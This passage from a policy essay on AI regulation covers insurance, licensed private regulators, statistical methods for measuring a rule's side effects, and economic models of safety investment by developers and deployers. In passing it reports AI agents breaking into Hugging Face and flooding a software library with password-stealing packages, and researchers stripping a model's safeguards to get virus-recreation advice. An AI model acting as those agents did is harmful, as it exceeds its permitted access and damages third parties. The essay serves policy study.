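Trout argues that insurance can reduce risk only where something already makes firms too careless. Firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, expect a government bailout, be racing for market share, or have overconfident founders. Trout finds several of these conditions among frontier AI developers. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers. Customers can abandon an unsafe product, which already gives firms some reason to be careful, but a stranger whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack has no such influence over the developer.

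The insurer must then prevent losses. It can make the developer pay the first part of any claim, raise the premium for risky behaviour, inspect, insist on particular safeguards, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. Insurers don't always do these things. Trout reports that some have set premiums too low in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

For this reason he rejects a broad mandate under which developers could buy cheap cover from anyone. He proposes a specialised monopoly insurer that would cover a few large developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The law would stop developers from using their own subsidiaries as insurers. A monopolist would have no rival that could take its business by applying looser checks, and the members of a mutual would have reason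 to monitor one another because they would share the losses.

The main difficulty is again a shortage of expertise. Car insurers can learn from millions of crashes, but no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. An insurer would have to judge a developer's safeguards directly, which takes the same scarce experts that a regulator needs. Trout recognizes the problem and studies how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer as well, and the developer would again be judgment-proof for the damages that neither could pay.

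### Licensed private regulators

Trout treats insurance as one of several market-based ways to regulate AI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another, "regulatory markets", in 2023. The government would set the level of safety it wants and license private bodies to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these bodies. Each body would design its own tests and procedures, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that performed badly.

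One such body might specialise in trying to break models out of their sandboxes, while another studied their internal workings. These bodies could attract AI researchers by paying more than a government department does, and they could change a test within weeks. Unlike in self-regulation, the public would still set the goal through its legislature.

The greatest danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Stout's objection that the developer pays its own assessor applies here, and the developer can also switch to a different regulator. A government could assign regulators to developers at random, or punish the lenient ones. But to punish leniency it would first have to notice it, and since catastrophes are rare, a lax regulator might have a clean record for years. Capture matters more if certification also protects a developer in court, as California's SB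 813 proposed.

Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027. It would not be a licensed regulator, but if a government adopted its standards, three of the regulated companies would have helped write the requirements.

Companies can influence fixed rules too. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a complete blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, while US policymakers were still looking for an approach. But anyone can read a blueprint or a bill and object to a clause that favours its author, whereas the public may never hear that a private regulator has accepted a weak test.

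### Where the three views part

Critics of regulation expect firms to take care without being forced, and events in 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its security incidents and later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said no incident had prompted the decision. Defenders of rules can answer that OpenAI tightened its controls only after its agents had broken into another company. OpenAI itself complains that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

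The cancelled release is harder to explain with the race theory. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had the stronger models at the time, so OpenAI held back while it was behind. Players in the experiment tended to do the opposite. One decision about a model that users might have disliked doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that a firm that is behind sometimes holds back.

Supporters of flexible regulation and defenders of fixed rules disagree about whether officials can update a rule in time. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that its own safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A legislature knows less about the models and moves more slowly, so it is unlikely to do better. Defenders of fixed rules reply that a statute can leave the details to an agency, as New York's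 does, but agencies miss deadlines too, as the EU's late guidance shows. The need for updates also depends on the rule, since a list of required tests may be obsolete within a year, while a 72-hour reporting deadline needs little updating.

They also disagree about what happens if the law comes too late. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want oversight to begin during research and development, before anyone knows exactly what a model will do. They describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and his co-authors acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but once people have downloaded a model, no later law can recall every copy.

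The critics can point out that rules can also cause permanent losses. Repealing a rule that delayed a medical treatment does not bring back the patients who died during the delay. The critics are also right that late action sometimes works. When a company runs a model on its own servers, a government can have it switched off, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Waiting is therefore much riskier with open-weight models than with models that stay on a company's computers.

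## How the side effects of a rule can be measured

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rule, so they need a comparison group to test the critics' four predictions. They might use firms in another country, firms slightly too small for the rule to cover, or firms exempted by lottery.

### Before and after, with a comparison group

Suppose a new law covers large AI developers. They run an average of 50 safety tests on each model in the year before it starts and 54 in the year after. Over the same two years, small developers, which the law doesn't cover, go from 30 tests to 40, perhaps because testing software became cheaper. If the large developers would also have added ten tests without the law, then the law reduced their testing by six tests per model, even though the number of tests rose.

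Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. It assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

Italy abruptly banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, which let researchers measure the effects of a real rule. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal on the code-sharing site GitHub, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut the Italians' coding activity by 6.4%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered only the four days before and after the ban began, and found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers.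 Both results may be right, since programmers plan, write and test software over weeks, and an effect might not appear within four days. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians were getting round the ban with software that hides a user's location. That would make the ban look less harmful than it was, although Bonabi and colleagues concluded that it made little difference to their figures.

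### Firms on either side of a line

When a rule applies only above a threshold, researchers can look for side effects by comparing developers just above it with those just below. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit from a developer with $510 million in revenue but not from one with $490 million, and two such firms are probably much alike otherwise. If firms just above the threshold do less testing of their own than firms just below it, the audit is the likely reason. Comparing large developers with small ones can mislead, because a company like OpenAI differs from a small start-up in much more than its legal duties.

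Comparing firms just above and just below a rule's size limit works only if firms don't choose which side they are on. *Adults in the room* (2023) studied small companies around a size limit below which no audit was required. If companies had trimmed their revenue to avoid an audit, those just below the limit would have been an unusual group, and comparing them with companies just above it would have been unfair. The study looked for a cluster of companies just below the limit and found none.

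Frontier AI has too few firms for this method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, listed 33 models up to mid-2025 that were trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and they came from about a dozen developers. Outsiders also can't always tell whether a model meets the threshold. Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 models did. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch may estimate the computing power used in training from the model's test scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, Epoch estimated that the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

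*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above the EU threshold will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. But a developer probably makes many of its safety decisions once, for all its models, so a researcher can learn much less from 20 models made by one company than from 20 models made by 20 companies.

### Firms that cluster below a line

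If firms dodge a threshold, that is evidence that the rule is costly to them. More firms than expected will turn up just below the line, and fewer just above it. To measure this "bunching", a researcher sets aside the data near the line, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and counts how many more firms are just below the line than the curve implies. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of money launderers who keep payments below the amount that triggers an alert, gives the two assumptions behind the method. The first is that people manipulate their figures in only one direction and within a limited range. The second is that the figures would be smoothly distributed without manipulation.

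*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) finds a very large effect in Colombian public purchasing, where officials estimate a contract's value in advance and stricter procedures apply above certain amounts. About 58,000 contracts were in the last five percent below the limit for small purchases, where the smooth curve predicts only about 8,000. Some of the excess has an innocent explanation, since over 12,000 contracts had an estimated value exactly equal to the limit, which the law allows, but most of it remains when those contracts are excluded.

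A cluster just below a threshold can still mislead, because firms may be under-reporting their size rather than staying small. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and French tax data show a peak of firms with 49. Economists took this as a sign that firms were refusing to grow, and Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the data to estimate what the rules cost. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) puts that estimate at 3.4% of GDP. It also counted employees again from social security records, and the peak disappeared. Many firms had grown past 50 employees but reported 49, with little risk of punishment. The rules were therefore probably less costly than economists had thought, and many firms weren't obeying them.

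An AI researcher could look in the same way for models that developers stopped training at, say, 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer usually supplies that figure, as French employers did theirs, so a regulator would want to check it against invoices for computing time. Even if the figures were accurate, a cluster of models just below the threshold wouldn't show that the rule had held capabilities back. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes ways to make a model more capable with less computing power in training, such as teaching it from another model's answers or giving it more computing power when it responds to users. New York closes one gap by counting the fine-tuning that a developer later does on its own model, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. To measure the rule's effect on capabilities, researchers would have to test the models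 below the threshold as well as count them.

### Drawing lots

Another approach is to assign people to groups at random. Bonabi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task about 56% faster than those without it. Random assignment prevents keener programmers from distorting the result by choosing the assistant for themselves.

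A regulator could assign a rule the way that experiment assigned a tool. Suppose 200 hospitals use AI to read X-rays. The regulator picks 100 at random and requires their doctors to check each result by a fixed procedure. It tells the other 100 only to prevent harm, and inspects all 200 equally strictly. Researchers then insert known errors into the AI's output and count how many the doctors catch. Comparing the two groups would directly test the prediction about weaker judgement.

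This method would also separate the effect of a rule's fixed form from the effects of everything else about the rule, which the other methods seldom do. If a study found that developers covered by New York's law had cut their testing, it couldn't show whether a duty of "reasonable care" would have done the same, because it would have compared the law only with no law.

A lottery is much less promising for frontier developers. If ten firms were split into two groups of five, one unusual firm could decide the result. A government would also struggle to defend exempting a developer by lot if that developer then caused a disaster. It could more easily apply the rule to every firm and draw lots for the starting dates.

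Existing laws allow a rough comparison between forms of rule. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that a developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident in New York and 15 days in California, while the EU asks for a report "without undue delay". A researcher could compare when one developer reported the same incident to each authority. However, the developer might send all three reports at once, and New York's deadline would then have determined the timing of the other two.

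### Why AI laws are hard to study

The Italian ban was useful to researchers because it came without warning, whereas developers have had a year to prepare for New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027. If a developer prepared by raising its testing from 50 to 60 runs per model in the autumn of 2026, a study comparing December with the following spring would miss the increase and make the law appear to have had no effect. Researchers can use a baseline from before anyone expected the law, but the models of 2024 are a poor guide to those of 2027.

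Laws also tend to follow bad news. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's governor ordered officials to recommend changes to the state's reporting law. Suppose incidents had doubled from 10 to 20 in a year and were on course to double again, but a new law held the next year's total to 30 instead of 40. Anyone who compared only the years before and after the law would see a 50% rise and might blame the law. If a legislature instead acts after one exceptionally bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever the law does, and the law might be wrongly credited with the improvement.

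The hardest problem is that developers release the same model around the world. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the developer is based. Few companies would build a separate version for New Yorkers, so if the law makes a model safer, people in Texas get the safer model too. A study comparing incidents in the two states would find no difference, even if the law had a large effect.

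Rules for organisations that use AI are easier to study than rules for frontier developers, because researchers can compare a hospital in Lyon, which must follow EU law, with a similar hospital outside the EU, which often does not have to. Evidence about human oversight will therefore probably be better than evidence about how careful frontier developers are.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose ten developers work under a safety law for three years, or 30 "developer-years" in total, and none of them causes a catastrophe. If each developer has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the developers' outcomes are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰. If *p* is 2%, that chance is about 55%, so a clean record would not be surprising. If *p* is 10%, the chance is only about 4%.

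By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 9.5% a year. A quick approximation, called the rule of three, puts the upper limit after *n* trials without an event at about 3/*n*, which here is 3/30, or 10%.

That is a very weak result. If each developer had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the ten developers would be expected to cause three in three years, so the clean record rules out only rates of about 10% or higher. It can't show whether the law halved a rate of 4% or doubled a rate of 2%, since even at 4% there is a 29% chance of three clean years. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 30 years with ten developers. If the developers share safeguards that could all fail together, their records aren't independent and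 the evidence is even weaker.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A car company can use more cars to finish sooner, but researchers studying AI rules can't add more frontier developers to their sample.

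### How many incidents a study needs

Smaller incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, are more common than catastrophes, so researchers could count those instead. If a rule halved them, and the regulated and unregulated groups used AI equally heavily, researchers would need about 46 incidents in the unregulated group and 23 in the regulated one to detect the difference reliably.

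Counts of rare events vary by chance, by roughly their square root, so a group with an expected count of 46 incidents will often have 39 or 53. If a second group is expected to have half as many, 23, the difference between the two counts varies by about √(46 + 23), or 8.3. The expected difference of 23 is about 2.8 times that variation, which is the ratio the usual conventions require. This ratio is the sum of 1.96, a threshold that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real halving (80% power). With ten incidents against five, the difference would be only 1.3 times its chance variation, and a study would usually miss it.

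If five unregulated developers had two serious incidents each per year, they would take more than four and a half years to reach 46 incidents, and AI would have changed greatly in the meantime. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. A fall of 20% would require about 350 incidents against 280, which would take 35 years to accumulate at the same pace.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but counting them separately would overstate the amount of data, because they were all part of one event at one company. It is better to measure things that happen often, such as safety tests or errors that human reviewers catch. However, a developer can run more tests without making its model safer.

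### When reported incidents rise and real ones fall

A law that requires developers to report incidents changes how many incidents are recorded as well as how developers behave. Suppose 40 serious incidents happen in a year and the public learns of a quarter of them, so 10 are recorded. A reporting law then makes firms more careful, and the number of incidents falls to 30, but firms report 80% of them, so 24 are recorded. The official count has more than doubled even though incidents have fallen by a quarter.

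The share of incidents that firms report depends heavily on how they read the law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face attack but not about an earlier one, in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. If firms start following the guidelines, they will report more incidents even if attacks don't increase.

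Legislators can cause a similar jump by changing the definition of a reportable incident. In California, three of the four kinds require physical harm to have happened already. LawAI wants the state to count autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's controls even when nobody is hurt. That would probably make the law more useful, but the figures from before and after the change would not be comparable.

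A reporting duty can also lower the number of problems reported without making anyone safer. California's large developers send the state summaries of the risks they have assessed internally, and a developer that looks less carefully will have less to report. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also warn companies against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Even road accidents, which governments have counted for generations, are underreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that American figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes.

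Developers could search their old logs for incidents that meet the new definition, and states could keep counting by the old definition for a year or two after a change. Software libraries and hosting companies could supply separate counts of attacks on their own systems. Otherwise, outside researchers will have little data. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York's public records law won't apply to the reports, and California publishes only a yearly summary.

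### The coming dates

Several duties begin in the next two years, and each needs measurements from before it starts.

| Start | New duty | What to measure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York: safety frameworks and incident reports | Tests per model, safety staff, past incidents under the new definition |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: high-risk uses such as hiring | Errors that human reviewers catch; products on sale inside and outside the EU |
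| 2 August 2028 | EU: AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts | Fault rates and dates of new products |
| 2028 | Illinois: yearly outside audits | Audits and tests that developers already pay for voluntarily |

New York's January start date looks firm, since the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. That leaves almost no time to collect a baseline, so researchers will have to reconstruct one from developers' records. Illinois's reporting duties also start in January, which will make it nearly impossible to separate their effect from New York's.

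The EU's high-risk duties offer the best opportunity to measure side effects, because they will cover many more firms and researchers can still collect baseline data. During the eight months between the two dates, researchers can compare systems already under the new duties, such as hiring software, with systems not yet under them, such as lift controls, although these are very different products. The exemption for older systems provides another test. If developers find the duties costly, they will hurry to put products on the market before 2 December 2027, and launches will cluster in the preceding weeks. But the EU has already postponed these duties once, and another delay would spoil both tests.

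The state laws may also change. A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would require yearly outside audits and cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Some developers with less than $500 million in revenue spend that much, and they are the natural comparison group for the Illinois audits. Researchers would lose that comparison group if New York audited them too.

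The prediction that systems will fail together needs a different baseline. Before each date, researchers could try one fixed set of attacks on every major model, keep some secret, and record which models fail on which attacks. Repeating the test afterwards could show whether the failures overlap more.

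## Whether minimum standards lead firms to cut their own safety work

Critics predict that firms doing more safety work than a rule requires will cut back towards the minimum once the rule applies, but it isn't obvious why a single firm would do this. Suppose a developer runs 50 safety tests on each model because customers pay more for a well-tested product, and a new law requires 30. Customers will still pay for the other 20 tests, so the firm has no reason to drop them unless meeting the minimum also shields it from lawsuits.

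But most AI products pass through at least two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a deployer adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a minimum standard for the deployer can make the finished product less safe. The paper, which later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the most precise version of the critics' claim.

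### Two firms and one product

Laufer gives an example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* A company sells software that summarises doctors' notes, built on a large developer's model. The developer trains and tests the general model and adds safeguards. The software company then checks how the model handles medical notes, adjusts it, arranges for people to review its output and watches for errors.

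In the mathematical model, a regulator first announces a minimum safety standard for the developer, the deployer, both or neither. The developer then decides how safe to make its model. The deployer sees the result and decides how much safety to add. Finally, the firms sell the product and divide the revenue. If either firm pulls out, neither earns anything.

Safety is a single number that starts at zero. Call the level that the developer reaches *x* and the level of the finished product *y*. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* × *y*. The developer receives a share δ of it and the deployer receives the rest. Reaching *x* costs the developer *c*₀*x*², and the deployer's addition costs *c*₁(*y* − *x*)². Because of the squares, each further step costs more than the one before. The two payoffs are:

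- Developer: δ*ry* − *c*₀*x*²
- Deployer: (1 − δ)*ry* − *c*₁(*y* − *x*)²

For example, if *r* and both cost parameters equal 1 and the revenue is split equally, the developer earns *y*/2 − *x*² and the deployer earns *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)².

The deployer moves last, so the calculation starts with its choice. Each extra unit of safety earns it 0.5 and costs twice the amount it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this and faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 0.25, and the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

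### How a floor of 0.49 lowers safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach at least 0.49. The firms already reach 0.50, so the rule looks harmless.

But the rule changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Without the rule, the deployer would still add only 0.25, and the product would earn half as much. With it, the deployer must raise safety from zero to 0.49 or leave the market. That costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the deployer stays and keeps about 0.005. The developer also receives 0.245 and spends nothing. This is more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

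The same reasoning shows that the floors that reduce safety are those between 0.375 and 0.50. A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 if the floor is above 0.375. The deployer can afford to do all the work only if half the floor is at least the floor squared, which is true up to 0.50. At exactly 0.50, the developer still stops investing, but safety does not change.

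Safety falls most when the floor is at the bottom of that range. A floor just above 0.375 cuts safety by about a quarter, while a floor of 0.49 cuts it by 2%. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the product would earn so little that the developer prefers to do its share of the work.

The range also depends on how the firms split the revenue. If the developer keeps only a fifth, it invests 0.1 to begin with and has little to cut, so the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.50. If it keeps four fifths, the range runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. A weak rule is therefore riskier when the developer has more bargaining power, as a large AI company probably does over a small software firm.

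These figures are based on a revenue split that the firms can't change after the regulator announces the rule. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate the split to maximize their combined payoff. With a floor of 0.49, the developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before. The deployer adds the other 0.245 and makes no profit. Safety still falls to 0.49, but the result in which the developer stops investing altogether depends on the fixed split.

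### Floors that make both firms better off

A floor above 0.50 can't lower safety, because it is higher than the level the firms would have reached without it. The table applies the paper's formulas to five sets of rules, with revenue again split equally.

| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer's safety level | Finished product | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
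| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict minimum standard for the deployer alone doubles safety. The developer invests slightly more than it did without rules, because otherwise the deployer would drop out and the developer would have nothing to sell. But the deployer makes no profit, so a small unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. A minimum standard for the developer alone also raises safety, but the developer pays for it.

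With minimum standards of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the deployer, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without rules. It may seem odd that they needed a law, since they could have agreed to do the extra work themselves.

The agreement fails without a legal floor because the developer has to spend first. Suppose the developer keeps its side and reaches 0.5. If the deployer then brings the product to 1.0 as promised, the deployer earns 0.25. If it adds only its usual 0.25, the product stops at 0.75 and the deployer earns 0.3125. The developer would then be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. Because the developer expects this, it doesn't do the extra work. A legal floor prevents the deployer from stopping early, which makes its promise believable. Economists call such a rule a commitment device.

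Laufer and colleagues prove that this works more widely. In the simple version of their model, requiring both firms to do slightly more safety work than they otherwise would always benefits both. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the resulting revenue, so both do too little. They suggest that this could explain why some companies ask for regulation. OpenAI's September 2026 call for national requirements fits that explanation, although it would also fit a wish to burden smaller rivals.

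Firms could also commit to a level of safety without a law. The deployer could promise in a contract to reach 1.0 and accept a penalty if it fell short. It could also refuse to buy an AI model whose safety was below 0.25, which would stop the developer from exploiting a weak rule. In the theoretical model, however, the firms can agree only on how to divide revenue. The result is therefore most relevant where it is hard to write a safety requirement into a contract or to prove a breach.

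### When weak rules backfire

Laufer and colleagues prove that the example holds more generally. If the firms choose only their level of safety, costs rise with the square of the safety work, and both firms receive some of the revenue, there is always a minimum standard for the deployer alone that lowers safety. That standard is always below the level of safety the firms would have reached without it.

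In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose performance as well as safety. The result still holds as long as the market gives each firm a reason to invest in both. If buyers pay only for performance, the firms do no safety work for a minimum standard to reduce.

The effect therefore shrinks as buyers care less about safety. If buyers in the example paid half as much for each unit of safety, the product would reach a safety level of only 0.25 without rules. Floors between about 0.19 and 0.25 would backfire, a range half as wide as before.

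The cut in firms' own safety work can disappear if safety work makes performance more expensive, for example because a cautious AI model refuses too many harmless requests. The paper measures this conflict with a coefficient that is zero when safety and performance work don't affect each other's cost. With the other cost parameters set to 1, the proof requires a coefficient below 0.5 if buyers value performance twice as much as safety, and below 0.1 if they value it ten times as much. Beyond the limit, a firm does best to put all its effort into performance, so it has no safety work to cut.

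The model is better at explaining how a weak rule could increase ordinary errors than how it could make a catastrophe more likely, because it includes only what buyers pay for. A hospital will pay extra for software that makes fewer mistakes in patients' notes, but probably much less extra for software that refuses to help a stranger design a virus. Developers may have other reasons to prevent catastrophes, such as fear of ruin, but the model leaves these out.

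Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when a minimum standard applies only to the developer. The three American state laws put their duties on developers, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

The effect of the EU's law is harder to predict because it regulates both developers and deployers, and a duty on the developer helps only if it is demanding enough. In the worked example, a developer required to reach 0.1 can still cut its safety work from 0.25 to 0.1, and a floor on the deployer between 0.395 and 0.50 still lowers safety. This risk disappears only when the developer's floor reaches 0.25, the level it would have chosen without any rules. The EU requires developers to test their models but doesn't set a score they must achieve, so nobody can yet say whether its requirement is demanding enough.

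A single minimum standard for many industries creates another problem, because it may be strict for one and weak for another. In one simulation by Laufer and colleagues, a developer supplied three deployers in different fields. When the regulator imposed the same minimum on all three deployers and none on the developer, two of the three products became less safe. An EU regulator that set one standard for hiring, biometric identification and lifts could face the same problem.

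The same side effect can occur without a fixed numerical requirement. If the law required deployers only to take "reasonable care", and everyone expected the courts to demand a level of about 0.49, the developer could cut its safety work just as before. A vague standard might discourage the developer slightly, because if the courts demanded 0.55 instead, a deployer that had to do all the work would lose money and might leave the market. But the side effect comes mainly from setting the requirement too low and applying it to the wrong firm.

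### A model in which weak rules don't backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain and reaches a different result. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies bear the losses from such accidents, while the developer bears none directly.

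The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. More training makes accidents less likely, but each additional example prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

Tsoy finds that a minimum standard never reduces safety investment, whether it applies to the developer or to the agencies. A minimum below the current level changes nothing, and one above it raises total investment. The agencies' behavior without a rule explains this result.

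Suppose each agency wants its chatbot to have the equivalent of 1,000 safety examples, and the developer's training is worth 400. The agency adds 600. If the developer's contribution fell to 300, the agency would add 700 even without a law, because 1,000 would still be the most profitable total. The developer can therefore already shift work to the agencies, and a legal minimum of 900 gives it no new opportunity to do so. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, a deployer without a floor always adds 0.25, so a developer that cuts its own work ends up with a less valuable product. A weak floor changes this by forcing the deployer to fill the gap.

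The difference comes from the assumptions about costs and benefits. Tsoy assumes that each extra training example costs an agency the same amount but does less good than the last, so the agency aims for a particular total number of examples. Laufer and colleagues assume that each unit of safety brings in the same revenue but costs more to add than the last, so the deployer aims to add a particular amount of safety.

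In Tsoy's model, the developer has a reason not to cut its work because the firms settle the price of access after it has invested. If the developer does less, an agency that must add 700 examples instead of 600 has less money left to pay for access. In the other model, the firms settle the revenue split before the developer invests, so the developer keeps half of the revenue even if the deployer does all the work.

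If the legal minimum rises to 1,200, each agency adds 800 examples and the developer still contributes 400. A developer with enough customers might increase its own training instead, since it can do the work once and all of them benefit. Strict rules reduce profits in this model, and a rule that is too demanding could make the agencies stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the contrast with Laufer and colleagues partly to their simplified costs and partly to the way they treat bargaining and competition between deployers. Competition probably matters less than the other factors, because in Tsoy's calculations an agency's choice of how much safety training to add doesn't depend on how much its rivals add. But this remains uncertain, because Laufer and colleagues say they looked mainly at a single deployer and left competition between several to future research.

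### What both models leave out

Tsoy's model covers common, relatively minor failures, such as offensive answers and bad advice, which become rarer in a predictable way as a developer adds training data. It excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that regulators catch every violation. If a developer could pretend to have met the minimum, a rule might have no effect.

Laufer and colleagues model only one developer. In the example with a floor of 0.49, the deployer's payoff falls from 0.1875 to 0.005. A rival developer could offer it a model that had already reached 0.25, and the deployer would have a strong reason to switch. Competition might therefore prevent much of the damage, provided that deployers can tell which models are safer and can switch suppliers cheaply. Tsoy discusses markets with several developers only briefly, and argues that competition would lower the price of access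 without changing how much anyone invests in safety.

In both models, a deployer can add safety but can't remove it. Real deployers can do both, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its protections. If that happened often, a minimum standard for deployers would have a benefit that both models leave out, because it would stop deployers from undoing the developer's safety work.

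Both models also assume that one firm's work can partly replace the other's. In practice, a company that summarises medical notes can check whether the summaries leave out a patient's allergies, but it may have no way to find a hidden weakness in the underlying AI model. Fast Company Middle East makes a similar point. If a legal test detects such weaknesses, the deployer can't make up for a careless developer and will have to buy a better AI model. If the test misses them, the product can pass even though the developer has cut important work, and the harm could be greater than the model predicts.

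Neither paper measures the effect of a real law. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that his model is "not a measure of any existing law". He uses it to show that a weak rule can backfire even when everyone obeys it. Tsoy shows that this no longer holds under different assumptions, which are at least as plausible for routine safety training.

### How to find out

Researchers can test the main disagreement before any new law takes effect. In a field with no minimum standard, they could test the safety of products built on different general-purpose models and of the models themselves. If deployers make up for a less safe model, as Tsoy assumes, the finished products should be about equally safe. If deployers add a fixed amount of safety, as Laufer and colleagues assume, a less safe model should lead to a less safe product. Careful deployers may choose safer models, which could bias the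 comparison. To address this, researchers could follow the same deployer's product when its supplier replaces the model with a safer or less safe one.

Testing the critics' claim requires comparing models from before and after a duty falls on deployers alone. The EU's high-risk rules come close to this case because they will add duties for firms that build hiring software but leave the duties of general-purpose model developers largely unchanged. Before the rules start in December 2027, researchers could test how general-purpose models treat job applicants, for example by giving them identical CVs under different names, and then repeat the tests on later models.

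Since developers sell the same models around the world, researchers would have to compare uses of the models instead of countries. Suppose the average score on hiring tests rises from 70 to 72 after the rule starts, while scores on similar tests for uses without new duties rise from 70 to 80. Developers would then seem to be neglecting work they expect deployers to do. But to show that the rule had backfired, researchers would also have to find that the finished hiring products were less safe than they would have been without it. If deployers added more than developers had cut, the rule would still have improved safety.

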